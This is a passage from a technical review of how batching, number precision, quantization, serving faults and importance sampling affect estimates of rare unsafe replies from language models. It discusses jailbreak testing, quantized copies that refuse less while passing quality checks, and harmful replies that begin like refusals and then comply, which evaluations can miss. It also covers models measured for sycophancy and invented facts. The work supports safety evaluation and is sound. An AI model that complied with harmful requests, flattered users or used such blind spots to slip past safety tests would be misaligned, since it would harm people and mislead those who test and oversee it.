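The two DeepSeek models write out long reasoning before they answer, so they have more chances to diverge. A standard deviation of 9.15 points over 12 runs means that the best and worst runs differed by at least 17.5 points, or six of the 30 problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was only 1.04 points. Individual replies can change far more than the average score, however, and the model's text still diverged on more than 90% of those problems in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

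Yuan and colleagues also tested random sampling at temperature 0.7. With 16 runs per AIME problem, the Qwen-based DeepSeek model's average accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.7 points over six hardware combinations in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. With 64 runs, the figures were 0.4 and 0.7. Ordinary sampling randomness would produce much the same spread. If $p$ is the chance of solving a problem and $p(1-p)$ averages 0.1, the standard error is 1.4 points with 16 runs and 0.7 with 64. Their interpretation, that limited precision causes most of the spread and that BF16 may need substantially more runs, is therefore doubtful. A rounding difference that changes one token effectively replaces the rest of that run with a fresh random draw, which makes the run unrepeatable without necessarily changing the average.

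Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, looked at the token probabilities themselves. They ran test questions 50 times alongside randomly chosen other questions, using four models and four types of processor. The probabilities varied noticeably between about 0.1 and 0.9 and hardly at all near 0 or 1, even though the logits varied by similar amounts throughout. This follows from softmax. If a token's logit changes by a small amount $\delta$ and the other logits stay the same, its probability changes by approximately

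$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\delta.$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, a probability of 50% rises to 52.5%, and a probability of 0.01% rises to 0.011%. The smaller probability grows by about 10%, and relative changes matter when the behaviour is rare. Fu and colleagues call the variation near zero negligible, which is true only in absolute terms.

Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches, whereas Yuan and colleagues found more in smaller ones. The two results needn't conflict. Fu and colleagues changed the neighbouring requests on a single GPU, while Yuan and colleagues compared batch sizes by measuring how much the probabilities changed between runs on two GPUs and runs on four.

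Two servers running the same model in different number formats can give different replies to the same request, even when everything else is fixed. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026), greedy replies in BF16 and FP16 diverged on 49–100% of prompts, depending on the model and test, although each format gave the same reply every time. For the small model TinyLlama, 59 of 100 mathematics prompts diverged. In 30 of those, the top two tokens had equal scores in BF16 where the replies split, and FP16's finer steps could separate them.

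### Batch-invariant kernels and their cost

A batch-invariant kernel splits each request's sums in the same way whatever else is in the batch. For attention, the part of the model that draws on earlier tokens, Thinking Machines Lab fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number. A sum over 1,000 earlier tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, even when another split would be faster.

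This guarantees identical greedy replies under any load, but only on one setup. A different type of GPU, a new software version or a different number of GPUs can still change the reply.

Both vLLM and SGLang now offer a batch-invariant mode, which is off by default. In Xin and colleagues' tests of vLLM 0.26.0 and a 2026 development version of SGLang, both modes worked as intended under greedy decoding. SGLang's mode was about as accurate on GSM8K as its standard settings. Both modes slow inference. *LLM-42*, *Detent* and *BlockLock* (2026) give figures for the slowdown, and *BlockLock* also proposes a faster alternative.

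| Measured by | Mode | Models | Cost compared with standard settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang | Llama-3.1-8B | 24–36% fewer tokens per second |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang | Llama-3.1-8B | 39–49% longer median wait |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang | Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.6–6.3 times as long per token |
| Xin and colleagues | vLLM | Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2.8–10.3 times as long per token |
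| *BlockLock* | vLLM | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B | More than twice as long |

The highest figures overstate how much the computation itself slows down, because they come from servers that received requests faster than they could answer them. All three sources also propose competing methods, so they have some interest in making the existing modes look slow. Thinking Machines Lab's early version took 55 seconds for a job that standard vLLM finished in 26, and 42 seconds after the lab improved the attention kernel.

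Research systems have considerably reduced the slowdown from deterministic inference. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that outputs vary because the serving program switches between kernels as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, fixes the choice of kernels in advance for the expected traffic. On average, it took 8–11% longer per token than the standard settings. *BlockLock* reports an overhead of 5.4–6.9% from keeping the batch shape fixed. *CoRun* (2026) also keeps ordinary kernels and pads batches to a repeatable shape.

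### Checking tokens afterwards, or rounding less

Gond and colleagues' method, LLM-42, lets the server generate tokens in the usual fast way and then checks them. The check reruns a block of recent tokens, typically 32 to 64, in a batch of fixed size, so its rounding is always the same. If all the tokens match, the server releases them. Otherwise, it keeps those before the first mismatch, takes the checker's token at that point and generates the rest again. It also replaces the stored intermediate results with the checker's, since an unnoticed rounding difference there could affect later tokens.

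This gives the same kind of guarantee as batch-invariant kernels, but the checks run only on requests that need a repeatable reply. In a test with 11 simultaneous requests, one of which needed a repeatable reply, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, compared with 931 for SGLang's standard settings and 415 for its deterministic mode. The method therefore suits a busy server with a small amount of test traffic, but suits one less well when every request needs a repeatable reply. In that case, Xin and colleagues measured median waits with LLM-42 four to five times as long as with their own system, Detent.

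Higher precision makes flips rarer but doesn't rule them out. It also helps when the hardware changes. Yuan and colleagues report that running entirely in FP32 doubles memory use and time compared with BF16. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, but up to 3.4% of replies still diverged in their tests.

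Using FP32 for only part of the model has less predictable effects. Du and colleagues recomputed just the final token scores in FP32 whenever the top two were nearly tied. This raised the share of replies that were identical in BF16 and FP16 by 22–36 percentage points on one type of GPU and slowed generation by less than 4%. Extending FP32 to more of the model reduced agreement from 63% to 44%, and the benefit disappeared in batches of eight or more.

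### What a fixed seed repeats

A seed fixes the random numbers used for sampling, but the token probabilities can still differ between runs. Suppose the program gives each token a segment of the interval from 0 to 1, with length equal to the token's probability, and picks the token whose segment contains the random number. In Yuan and colleagues' example, "know" would cover 0 to 0.4975 in one run and 0 to 0.4664 in the other. A random number of 0.48 would therefore select "know" in the first run and a different token in the second.

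On a shared server, the random numbers used for sampling can also depend on the batch. According to Gond and colleagues, the standard sampling function in PyTorch, the underlying software library, does not reproduce its draws when the batch changes. SGLang's deterministic mode therefore uses its own function, which calculates a random number for each token from the request's seed, adds it to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If these numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, this is equivalent to sampling from the softmax probabilities.

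Setting a seed does not always make outputs repeatable. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's seeded replies changed in all 20 test cases where a neighbouring request used greedy decoding or top-p, but not when every request used plain temperature sampling. For hosted models, the provider can also change the hardware or the model. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI offers a seed setting and an identifier for the system configuration but promises only "mostly consistent" outputs.

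If a server always returns the same output for the same request and seed, repeating a seed adds no information about the behaviour rate. Suppose a model on such a server complies with a harmful request 3% of the time. Then 97% of seeds give a refusal, and sending the request 10,000 times with one of those seeds gives 10,000 copies of the same refusal. The upper bound on the compliance rate, at 95% confidence, is still 95%, the same as after a single refusal. With 10,000 different seeds, the tester gets 10,000 independent samples and can replay any of them.

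Rounding differences cannot replace sampling with different seeds. If a token that starts a refusal has a 97% probability and one that starts a compliant answer has 3%, their scores are about 3.5 apart. That is 28 BF16 steps for scores between 16 and 32, so rounding will almost never change which token scores higher. A thousand greedy replies from a busy server may therefore differ in wording yet include no compliant answers, even though sampling would start one about 3% of the time.

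### The objection to deterministic inference

Joshi and colleagues argue that making outputs repeatable is the wrong goal. They say that a language model defines a distribution over replies, and that reducing it to one reply per prompt hides the model's uncertainty, alternative lines of reasoning and rare dangerous outputs. They would prioritize keeping the distribution stable across seeds, hardware and batches, and keeping the meaning of replies stable, over making outputs identical bit for bit.

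Joshi and colleagues are right about tests that take one greedy reply per prompt. Angell and colleagues' comparison of greedy decoding with 10,000 samples showed how much such tests can miss. But batch-invariant kernels also work with random sampling, so this is an objection to greedy decoding rather than to deterministic inference. Xin and colleagues generated 512 replies at temperature 1 with fixed seeds, and Detent reproduced all of them bit for bit in different batches. Changing the seeds would have given different replies, so the distribution could still be measured. Joshi and colleagues distinguish deliberate sampling from numerical variation, but their case against deterministic inference rests largely on the harm of removing sampling.

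Determinism makes an attack reliably repeatable once someone has found it, provided the attacker can send the same prompt and settings again. This helps an attacker who can retry only modestly, because an attack that works 10% of the time on an ordinary server has a 90% chance of working at least once in 22 attempts. Determinism also helps the developer, who can reproduce the harmful reply and check whether a fix works.

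The extra computing time needed for repeatable inference is a stronger objection when the aim is to estimate a rate. If repeatable inference takes twice as long, the same computing time yields half as many samples and a confidence interval about 41% wider. A tester could draw the samples on an ordinary server and save the text of every unsafe reply. Deterministic mode could then be used only for checks that need exact repetition, such as whether a software update has changed any replies.

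## How far batching and precision move unsafe rates

Rounding differences make a served model's replies hard to reproduce, but they should barely change how often it gives an unsafe reply when sampling. The earlier approximation for a single token, $\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\delta$, also applies to a whole behaviour if $p$ is the behaviour's probability and $\delta$ is the shift in its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

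Rounding a score between 16 and 32 to BF16 moves it by at most 0.0625, so 0.05 is a plausible shift for one token. A shift of that size would raise a rate of 0.0100% to about 0.0105%, a relative increase of 5%. With ten hits in 100,000 samples, the relative standard error is about $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 32%, six times that increase. Detecting the change with 80% power would take about 6,000 hits, or 60 million samples, from each setup.

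Shifts can accumulate over the tokens of a long reply, but the total would have to reach about 0.28 to match the sampling error from ten hits. Shifts that vary randomly around zero largely cancel. If they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average of a small rate rises by only about 0.1% (a factor of $e^{0.05^2/2}$).

Greedy tests are different because a small shift can flip the label when two openings are nearly tied. Suppose a prompt has a 49.4% chance of a compliant opening and 50.6% of a refusal. A shift of 0.05 swaps the two figures, so the greedy label changes from safe to unsafe. Under sampling, the unsafe reply would become only about 1.3 percentage points more likely. Greedy flips therefore come mostly from borderline prompts and are weak evidence about rare failures on prompts that the model firmly refuses.

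### Random noise and systematic shifts

Taking more samples averages out random rounding differences, but not a difference that persists throughout the test, such as one caused by a lower-precision copy of the model or a server fault.

To separate noise from a systematic shift, a tester can run the same prompts on both setups and count the flips in each direction. If each flip is equally likely to go either way, the difference between the two counts has a standard error equal to the square root of the total number of flips.

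*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) used this kind of comparison to study quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory. Kaya ran three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters under greedy decoding and compared each with its 8-bit and 4-bit copies. For two of the models, Kaya regenerated 100 replies with the original weights and got identical text every time, so random numerical noise could not explain those models' flips. In one test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and checked whether the model continued it. In another, Kaya gave the model jailbreak prompts and let it generate its own opening.

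| Copy and test | Prompts | Flips to harmful | Flips away | Net shift | Standard error if flips are random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 8-bit, supplied opening | 562 | 29 | 25 | +0.7 points | 1.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit, supplied opening | 562 | 68 | 33 | +6.2 points | 1.8 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit, own opening | 400 | 13 | 54 | −10.3 points | 2.0 points |

The 8-bit copy changed almost a tenth of the labels but not the unsafe rate. The two 4-bit copies shifted the rate by 3.5 and 5 standard errors, in opposite directions. The number of changed labels alone is therefore not enough to conclude that a model has become less safe.

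### Four studies of batching

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports four studies of whether batching changes safety labels under greedy decoding.

Study A covered 31,410 scored results from three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. It compared safety prompts with capability questions, which test knowledge and reasoning, at batch sizes from 1 to 32. Labels changed on 0.51% of the safety prompts and 0.14% of the capability questions. Much of this gap probably came from the automatic scorer, which often mistook a reworded refusal for a change in behaviour. A person reviewed 63 candidate flips and found that only 17 were real. Kadadekar estimates a corrected rate of about 0.16% for the safety prompts.

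The corrected rate is close to the uncorrected 0.14% for capability questions, so scoring errors may explain most of the apparent excess. The correction is also rough. With only 63 cases, sampling error alone leaves a range of about 0.10% to 0.23%, and no second reviewer checked the first one's judgments.

Study B extended the test to 15 models and 127,224 records. Safety labels flipped 0.94 times as often as capability labels, so they no longer showed a general excess of flips. Safety flip rates ranged from zero to 2.39% across models, and the type of safety training did not predict them. The best predictor was how often batching changed the model's text, with a correlation of 0.91. Some correlation is unavoidable because, with a consistent scorer, a label can change only if the text does. The measure is still useful for screening because comparing two texts requires no judge.

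Of the directional flips in Study B, 159 went from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. If half of the records came from safety prompts, the net shift of 78 toward refusal would lower the compliance rate by only about 0.12 percentage points.

In Study C, Kadadekar tested whether the other requests in a batch affect the outcome, varying them while keeping the batch size at eight. Across 14,250 records there was no overall effect, but the study could reliably detect only shifts of at least 4.7 percentage points, which is hundreds of times an unsafe rate of 0.01%. Kadadekar could also confirm in only 22.1% of cases that requests had shared a batch, which would tend to hide any effect. Of the 31 flips, 28 were towards unsafe behaviour.

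### Why the directions conflict

About two-thirds of the flips in Study B were towards refusal, while nine-tenths of those in Study C were towards unsafe behaviour. Either split would be very unlikely if each flip were an independent coin toss. But both studies tested prompts under several conditions, so one near-tied prompt can produce several flips. Study C's 31 flips came from three conditions and might involve only ten or so prompts. If the model happened to refuse most of those prompts in the comparison run, most flips would have to be towards compliance.

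Scoring is another possible cause. In Study A, 73% of the candidate flips were false on manual review, and the direction counts in Studies B and C did not get the same review. Kadadekar also describes Study C's scoring as pattern matching in the limitations but as a blinded model judge in the appendix.

The directions may also differ because each serving setup has its own rounding pattern. Kaya changed Llama-3.2-3B's weights in six random ways, each as large as the error from 4-bit rounding. Compliance changed by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, averaging −1.1. Batching causes much smaller changes, but a fixed rounding pattern could likewise move one model towards compliance and another towards refusal. Neither study therefore shows which way batching would shift a new model.

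### Removing the flips

Study D retested 55 cases whose labels had changed in Study A. Kadadekar ran each case under standard vLLM and then in its batch-invariant mode, on the same type of processor. Standard vLLM produced 22 label flips and 25 text changes, and the batch-invariant mode produced none. This is good evidence that batch-dependent arithmetic caused those 22 flips.

The 40% flip rate is not an estimate for ordinary prompts, because Kadadekar chose these cases for having flipped before. Even so, 33 of them did not flip again, and only 15 of the 22 flips went in the original direction. Batch-invariant mode gives a near-tied prompt the same reply in every batch, but that reply may be the unsafe one, so the mode doesn't make the model safer.

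All four studies used small models. They also mainly used FP16, whose steps are eight times finer than those of BF16, so a BF16 server might produce more flips.

### Larsen's higher flip rates

Larsen found far more flips under greedy decoding, on 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts depending on the model.

Part of the gap with Kadadekar's 0.16% comes from how each study counts flips. Larsen counted a prompt as flipped if any of five replies got a different label. Two randomly chosen replies disagree 40% of the time when one reply in five differs, and 60% of the time when two differ. The 5.1% for Llama 3.1 8B therefore corresponds to about 2–3% for a single pair of runs. Larsen also used three labels instead of two, and many of the prompts were borderline requests for copyrighted text.

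The judge sometimes labelled identical replies differently, which accounts for at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips. The true number could be about 51 if the judge was as inconsistent on all 876 prompts as on the 154 with identical replies. For Llama, the same calculation gives only one or two of roughly 45 flips, so differences in the text probably caused most of them. Larsen could not run this check for Gemma 3 or Qwen 3.

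### Quantized copies

Quantization can have a much larger effect than batching. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, a standard quality score held steady or improved while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, which use sample text to choose the 4-bit values.

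The largest drop was for Llama-3.2-1B under GPTQ. Its quality score also rose by 8.5 points, which is hard to attribute to rounding alone. The two versions may have differed in something else, such as how the program formatted the prompts.

Kadadekar found that Llama-3.2-3B refused direct harmful requests 20.9 points less often after GPTQ quantization. In Kaya's tests, however, a GPTQ copy of the same model complied with jailbreak prompts 5.2 points less often than the original. The prompts differed, and the text used to choose the 4-bit values may have differed too, but knowing that a model was quantized with GPTQ isn't enough to predict the effect. Kaya's results also depended on the particular quantized copy. Q4_K_M, another 4-bit format, produced no significant shift in either of the two models Kaya tested with it.

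Lower compliance doesn't necessarily mean a safer model. Kaya's default 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B also had a 5.7-point higher refusal rate on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. The measured shift also depends on who labels the responses. For Qwen2.5-3B with a supplied opening, the shift was 19.4 points using Kaya's human labels (interval 6.0 to 33.4) and 6.2 points using the judge's.

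Ordinary quality checks can miss these changes. When Kaya applied only half of the 4-bit rounding error to Llama-3.2-3B, compliance with jailbreak prompts already fell by 5.8 points, although the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 4-bit Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy on medical questions better than the other models in the study, but its refusal rate for harmful medical requests fell from 37.3% to 30.7%. Safety measures can also change in opposite directions. In *Jagged Robustness* (2026), compliance with harmful requests rose in a 4-bit format but fell by 1.3 points in an 8-bit one, while deception rose in both.

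These shifts come from greedy tests in which unsafe replies were common, so they don't directly measure rare behaviour. In Kaya's test of Qwen2.5-3B, the unsafe rate rose from 18.0% to 24.2%, a log-odds shift of about 0.37. As a rough guide, the same shift would raise a rare behaviour's rate from 0.0100% to 0.0145%. That increase would be hard to detect from a few unsafe replies, but it would bias every sample from the quantized copy in the same way.

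### Faults in a serving system

Systematic changes can also appear and disappear without a new model release. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that degraded Claude's replies in August and September 2025. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of the model's requests from 5 August and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, such as Thai characters in an English reply.

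The third fault followed an attempt to fix a precision problem. Some steps ran in BF16 and others in FP32, so they could produce different results for which token was most likely, and that token sometimes disappeared from the options. The fix exposed a bug in a fast routine for finding the most likely tokens. The routine sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

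Losing the likeliest token could seriously affect safety, because on a harmful request that token often begins a refusal. Anthropic's account concerns the quality of replies and gives no unsafe rates, but a simple formula shows what a fault could do. If a share $f$ of requests reaches a faulty server with unsafe rate $p_f$, and the normal rate is $p$, the overall rate is

$$r = (1-f)\,p + f\,p_f.$$

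If a model's unsafe rate is normally 0.01% but 1% on a faulty server, sending 0.8% of traffic to that server nearly doubles the overall rate, to 0.018%. Sending 16% raises it to 0.17%.

A test could easily miss such a fault because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request reached the wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there too. If 10,000 requests each had an independent 0.8% chance of reaching a faulty server, about 80 would reach one. If routing instead kept the whole test on one server, the test would most likely miss the fault, although every request could also go to a faulty server.

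Anthropic says its evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the evaluations were too noisy. It planned to develop more sensitive tests and run them continuously on its production systems.

Changes to the product around a model can have similar effects. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in spring 2026 to three changes in its coding tool and related products. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort on 4 March, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning on 26 March, and told the model to write less on 16 April. It had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April. The changes did not affect the API, so a tester using the API would have measured a different system from the one coding-tool users had.

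### What to record

A safety test should record enough about the serving setup for someone else to repeat it or explain a different result.

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Serving engine, version and any batch-invariant mode | Standard vLLM flipped 22 of Study D's 55 labels, while batch-invariant mode flipped none |
| Number format, quantization method and exact model file | GPTQ copies of the same model gave shifts in opposite directions |
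| Processor type and number | Both can change rounding, even in batch-invariant mode |
| Batch-size limit and number of simultaneous requests | Both affect how the server groups its sums |
| Date and time of each request | Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% at its worst |

The reported number format should cover the KV cache, which stores results from earlier tokens, as well as the weights. A server can compress the cache separately, and *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) warns that this can weaken safety while the model still passes standard evaluations.

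Larsen's list of settings is a good example to follow. It includes the versions of vLLM and two underlying software packages, the processor, the batch size, the decoding settings, the maximum reply length and the judge's temperature. It omits the number format and the dates of the runs.

Testers of hosted models can't see most of these settings, but they can save the model name, the time of each request and any system identifier the provider returns. They should also spread the samples over several days and sessions and report whether they did. If the rates differ between days, they should cluster the standard error by day. When comparing two models, they should alternate requests between them so that a change in the service during the test is less likely to look like a difference between the models.

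A fixed set of borderline prompts, sampled every day, can help reveal changes in the service. A log-odds shift of 0.4 raises a 50% rate to about 60%, which is easy to detect with 1,000 samples a day. At a rate of 0.01%, the same shift would add only about one hit per 20,000 samples. The tester could therefore use the borderline prompts to detect a change in the service, but would still need new samples of the rare behaviour to measure how much its rate had moved.

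## Importance sampling from a less safe model

Naive sampling produces almost nothing but refusals. To estimate a per-prompt probability of 0.01% with a relative standard error of 9%, a tester needs about 1.25 million samples, of which about 125 will be hits. Importance sampling draws from a different model, called the proposal model, that misbehaves much more often, and counts each hit as a fraction of one to correct for the difference.

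### The estimator

For a fixed prompt, let $P(y)$ be the probability that the original model produces output $y$, and $Q(y)$ the probability that the proposal model does. Let $h(y)$ be 1 if the judge labels $y$ a hit and 0 otherwise. The tester draws $N$ outputs from the proposal model and calculates

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(y_i)\,h(y_i), \qquad w(y) = \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The ratio $w(y)$ is the importance weight. If the proposal produces a certain harmful reply 1,000 times as often as the original model, each appearance of that reply has a weight of 1/1,000 in the estimate.

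To see that the estimate is unbiased, average one term over everything the proposal might produce:

$$\sum_y Q(y)\,\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\,h(y) = \sum_y P(y)\,h(y) = p$$

The $Q(y)$ cancels, which leaves the original model's probability of a hit. This works only if $Q(y)$ is above zero for every harmful output that the original model could write, which is called the support condition. If the proposal can never produce some of those outputs, the estimate converges to the true probability minus those outputs' probability under the original model, however many samples the tester draws.

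Neither model has to generate an output for the tester to know its probability. A program feeds the finished text through the model and reads off the probability of each token given the tokens before it. The weight is the product of the per-token ratios:

$$w(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{L}\frac{P(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{Q(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

In practice the program adds the logarithms of the token probabilities, because the product of a thousand or more probabilities can be too small for a computer to store.

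Each probability must be calculated with its own model's decoding settings. If the original model uses top-p truncation, a harmful reply that contains a discarded token has $P(y) = 0$ and adds nothing to the estimate. If only the proposal model uses truncation, it may be unable to produce some harmful replies that the original model can, which violates the support condition.

The precision depends on how often the proposal produces hits and on how much their weights vary. Let $b$ be the proposal's hit rate, and let $V$ be the variance of the weights among hits, divided by the square of their mean. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the relative variance into these two parts:

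$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-b}{b} + \frac{V}{b}\right]$$

Suppose the original model has a 0.01% chance of a harmful reply, and the proposal raises this to 20% by making every harmful reply 2,000 times as likely. All harmful replies then have a weight of 0.0005, so $V = 0$. With 500 samples, the relative variance is $4/500$ and the relative standard error is about 9%. Sampling from the original model would take about 2,500 times as many samples to reach the same precision.

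### Missing half of the harmful outputs

The same proposal would be much less useful if it made only some kinds of harmful reply much more likely. Suppose half of the original model's probability of a harmful reply comes from blunt answers, which the proposal produces 20% of the time. The other half comes from answers that start like a refusal and then comply, which the proposal produces once in 10,000 samples. The support condition still holds, and the proposal produces these disguised answers twice as often as the original model does.

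The table assumes that each run has 100 blunt answers. The chance that 500 samples include no disguised answer is $0.9999^{500}$, or about 95%. In those runs the estimate is about 0.005%, half the true value. In almost all the other runs, one disguised answer appears, and its weight of 0.5 is 2,000 times that of a blunt answer.

| | No disguised answer | One disguised answer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs | 95.1% | 4.8% |
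| Estimate (truth: 0.01%) | 0.005% | 0.105% |
| Effective sample size of the hits | 100 of 100 | 1.1 of 101 |
| Share of the estimate from one sample | 1% | 95% |

The average over all runs is still 0.01%, so the estimator is unbiased even though almost every run is wrong by a factor of at least two. The true relative standard error is about 224%, but a tester who estimated this error from a typical run would get 9% and report an interval of roughly 0.004% to 0.006%, which excludes the true rate.

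The effective sample size is the usual check for uneven weights. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) gives the standard formula, which is equivalent to

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals the number of samples if all the weights are the same, and falls to 1 if a single sample has all the weight. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the formula to a 1992 paper by Kong and argue that its derivation makes too many assumptions for the formula to be a reasonable approximation.

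For rare behaviour, it matters which samples go into the effective sample size formula. If the tester includes the refusals, a typical run in the example has an effective sample size of about 400 out of 500, almost all of it from refusals. Taking 500 samples from the original model would give an effective sample size of 500 but usually no hits. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) describes this problem in general: checks based only on weights don't account for the quantity the tester wants to average. Restricting the formula to hits fixes this, but the result is still 100 out of 100 in the 95% of runs that miss the disguised answers.

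*Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (Xu, 2026) gives an extreme case in which the target distribution had eight separate clusters, or modes, and the sampler reproduced one exactly and left out the rest. It missed 87% of the target's probability, yet its effective sample size was about 99% of the maximum. Xu's samplers produce points in a continuous space, but the reason also applies to text. A proposal that matches part of the target perfectly gives constant weights on that part. Another common check is to look for a few extremely large weights, but *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) shows that this also fails to detect modes that never appear in the sample.

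With language models, the average weight provides another check without extra sampling. If the support condition holds for all outputs, the weights of all samples, including refusals, should average 1. An average well below 1 suggests that much of what the original model writes is rare under the proposal. Here, the missing answers lower the average by only 0.00005, which is too little to detect because random variation over 500 samples moves it by about 0.02.

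Xu also proves that no finite number of evaluations can certify that a sampler has missed nothing. A tester can still look for missing modes by sampling from the original model, which produces each kind of harmful output in the right proportions, and calculating each hit's weight under the proposal. In the example, ten such hits would include a disguised answer 99.9% of the time, and its weight of 0.5 would reveal the missing mode. Collecting ten hits takes about 100,000 samples, so the check makes most sense on a few prompts, or on prompts with higher rates of harmful output.

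The estimator gives a valid lower bound even if the proposal is poor. The estimate is never negative and is right on average, so it exceeds 20 times the true probability in at most 5% of runs. Dividing it by 20 therefore gives a 95% lower bound, provided the weights are exact and the judge makes no mistakes. A claim of safety requires an upper bound, which can't be obtained without an assumption about what the proposal covers.

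### A steered proposal

An earlier paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), applied importance sampling to prompts to estimate how often random inputs would lead small models to a particular output. Angell and colleagues instead fix the prompt and apply importance sampling to the model's replies, so their method estimates per-prompt probabilities.

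The proposed less safe model is a steered copy of the original. Steering shifts the numbers that pass between a model's layers while it writes, here in a direction associated with unsafe replies. Stronger steering produces more unsafe replies, but it also makes the copy's replies less like the original model's, so the importance weights vary more.

Mixing the models at every token also keeps the proposal close to the original. The next-token probabilities are then a weighted average of those from the steered and original models. Any positive share for the original guarantees the support condition, but it limits the importance weights only weakly. With a 10% share, the ratio for one token can't exceed 10, but the limit for 50 tokens is $10^{50}$.

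The other setting switches back to the original model after a chosen number of tokens. Every later token has a ratio of 1, so only the opening affects the weight. Suppose each steered token adds an independent random amount to the logarithm of the weight, with a standard deviation of 0.3. After ten steered tokens, the log weight has a standard deviation of 0.95, which corresponds to a factor of 2.6 in the weight. After 500, the standard deviation is 6.7, a factor of about 800. Switching works well if the opening determines whether the model complies, as in many refusals, but it would help less with behaviour that develops late in a reply.

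Angell and colleagues choose the three settings with the cross-entropy method. The ideal proposal would produce only harmful replies, in the same proportions as the original model does:

$$Q^*(y) = \frac{P(y)\,h(y)}{p}$$

Every sample would then be a hit with weight $p$, and the estimate would have no error. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing $p$, but we can measure how close other proposals come to it. Angell and colleagues draw replies using many random combinations of settings and keep the harmful ones, weighted by how likely the original model is to write them. They choose the combination that gives these replies the highest average log-probability. Testing another combination only requires rescoring the same replies.

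This selection, like the effective sample size, is unaffected by any kind of harmful reply that none of the trial settings produced. Angell and colleagues also selected one proposal per model using 10% of the requests and applied it to all of them, so the proposal may suit some requests much better than others.

### Checking against 10,000 samples

Angell and colleagues tested the method on the five models and 313 requests from their greedy-decoding comparison. They took 1,000 samples per request from the proposal and compared the estimates with reference values from 10,000 samples of the original model. Most estimates were close to the reference. In a separate comparison with 500 samples, for every model, the selected proposal had a lower mean squared error than proposals with other steering strengths.

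They also used harmless but leading questions to estimate how often models invented facts or were sycophantic, meaning that they flattered or agreed with the user at the expense of accuracy. With 20 questions for each behaviour and two models, importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size. The advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

Angell and colleagues summarise the saving as 10 to 20 times fewer samples, which is the ratio between the 10,000 samples in each reference and the 500 or 1,000 from the proposal. This ratio doesn't measure how many naive samples would have been equally accurate, and the references were too noisy to measure that for rare behaviour. At a true probability of 0.01%, a reference contains one hit on average and has a relative standard error of 100%. The real saving could be much larger than 20 times for some prompts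 and much smaller for others.

The comparison also excludes requests whose reference was zero. Judging by the counts from the repeated-sampling test, this removes about 26% of requests for Llama-3.1-8B and 82% for Olmo-3-7B. These are the requests where harmful replies are rarest and importance sampling would be most useful.

Excluding references with no hits also biases the remaining ones upward. At a true probability of 0.01%, about 37% of references drop out, and the rest are on average 58% too high. At 0.001%, about 90% drop out and the rest are all at least ten times too high, so a perfect importance-sampling estimate would look far too low against them. Counting could not check the lowest estimates in Angell and colleagues' rewording experiment. These are best read as the probability of the harmful replies that the proposal happened to produce.

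The measured advantage over naive sampling also depends partly on the minimum value allowed for estimates. Angell and colleagues compared estimates on a logarithmic scale and raised any below $10^{-6}$ to that value. If the reference is $10^{-4}$, a naive run with no hits therefore counts as wrong by a factor of 100, whereas a minimum of $10^{-5}$ would reduce that factor to 10. At a true probability of $10^{-4}$, about 90% of naive runs with 1,000 samples have no hits.

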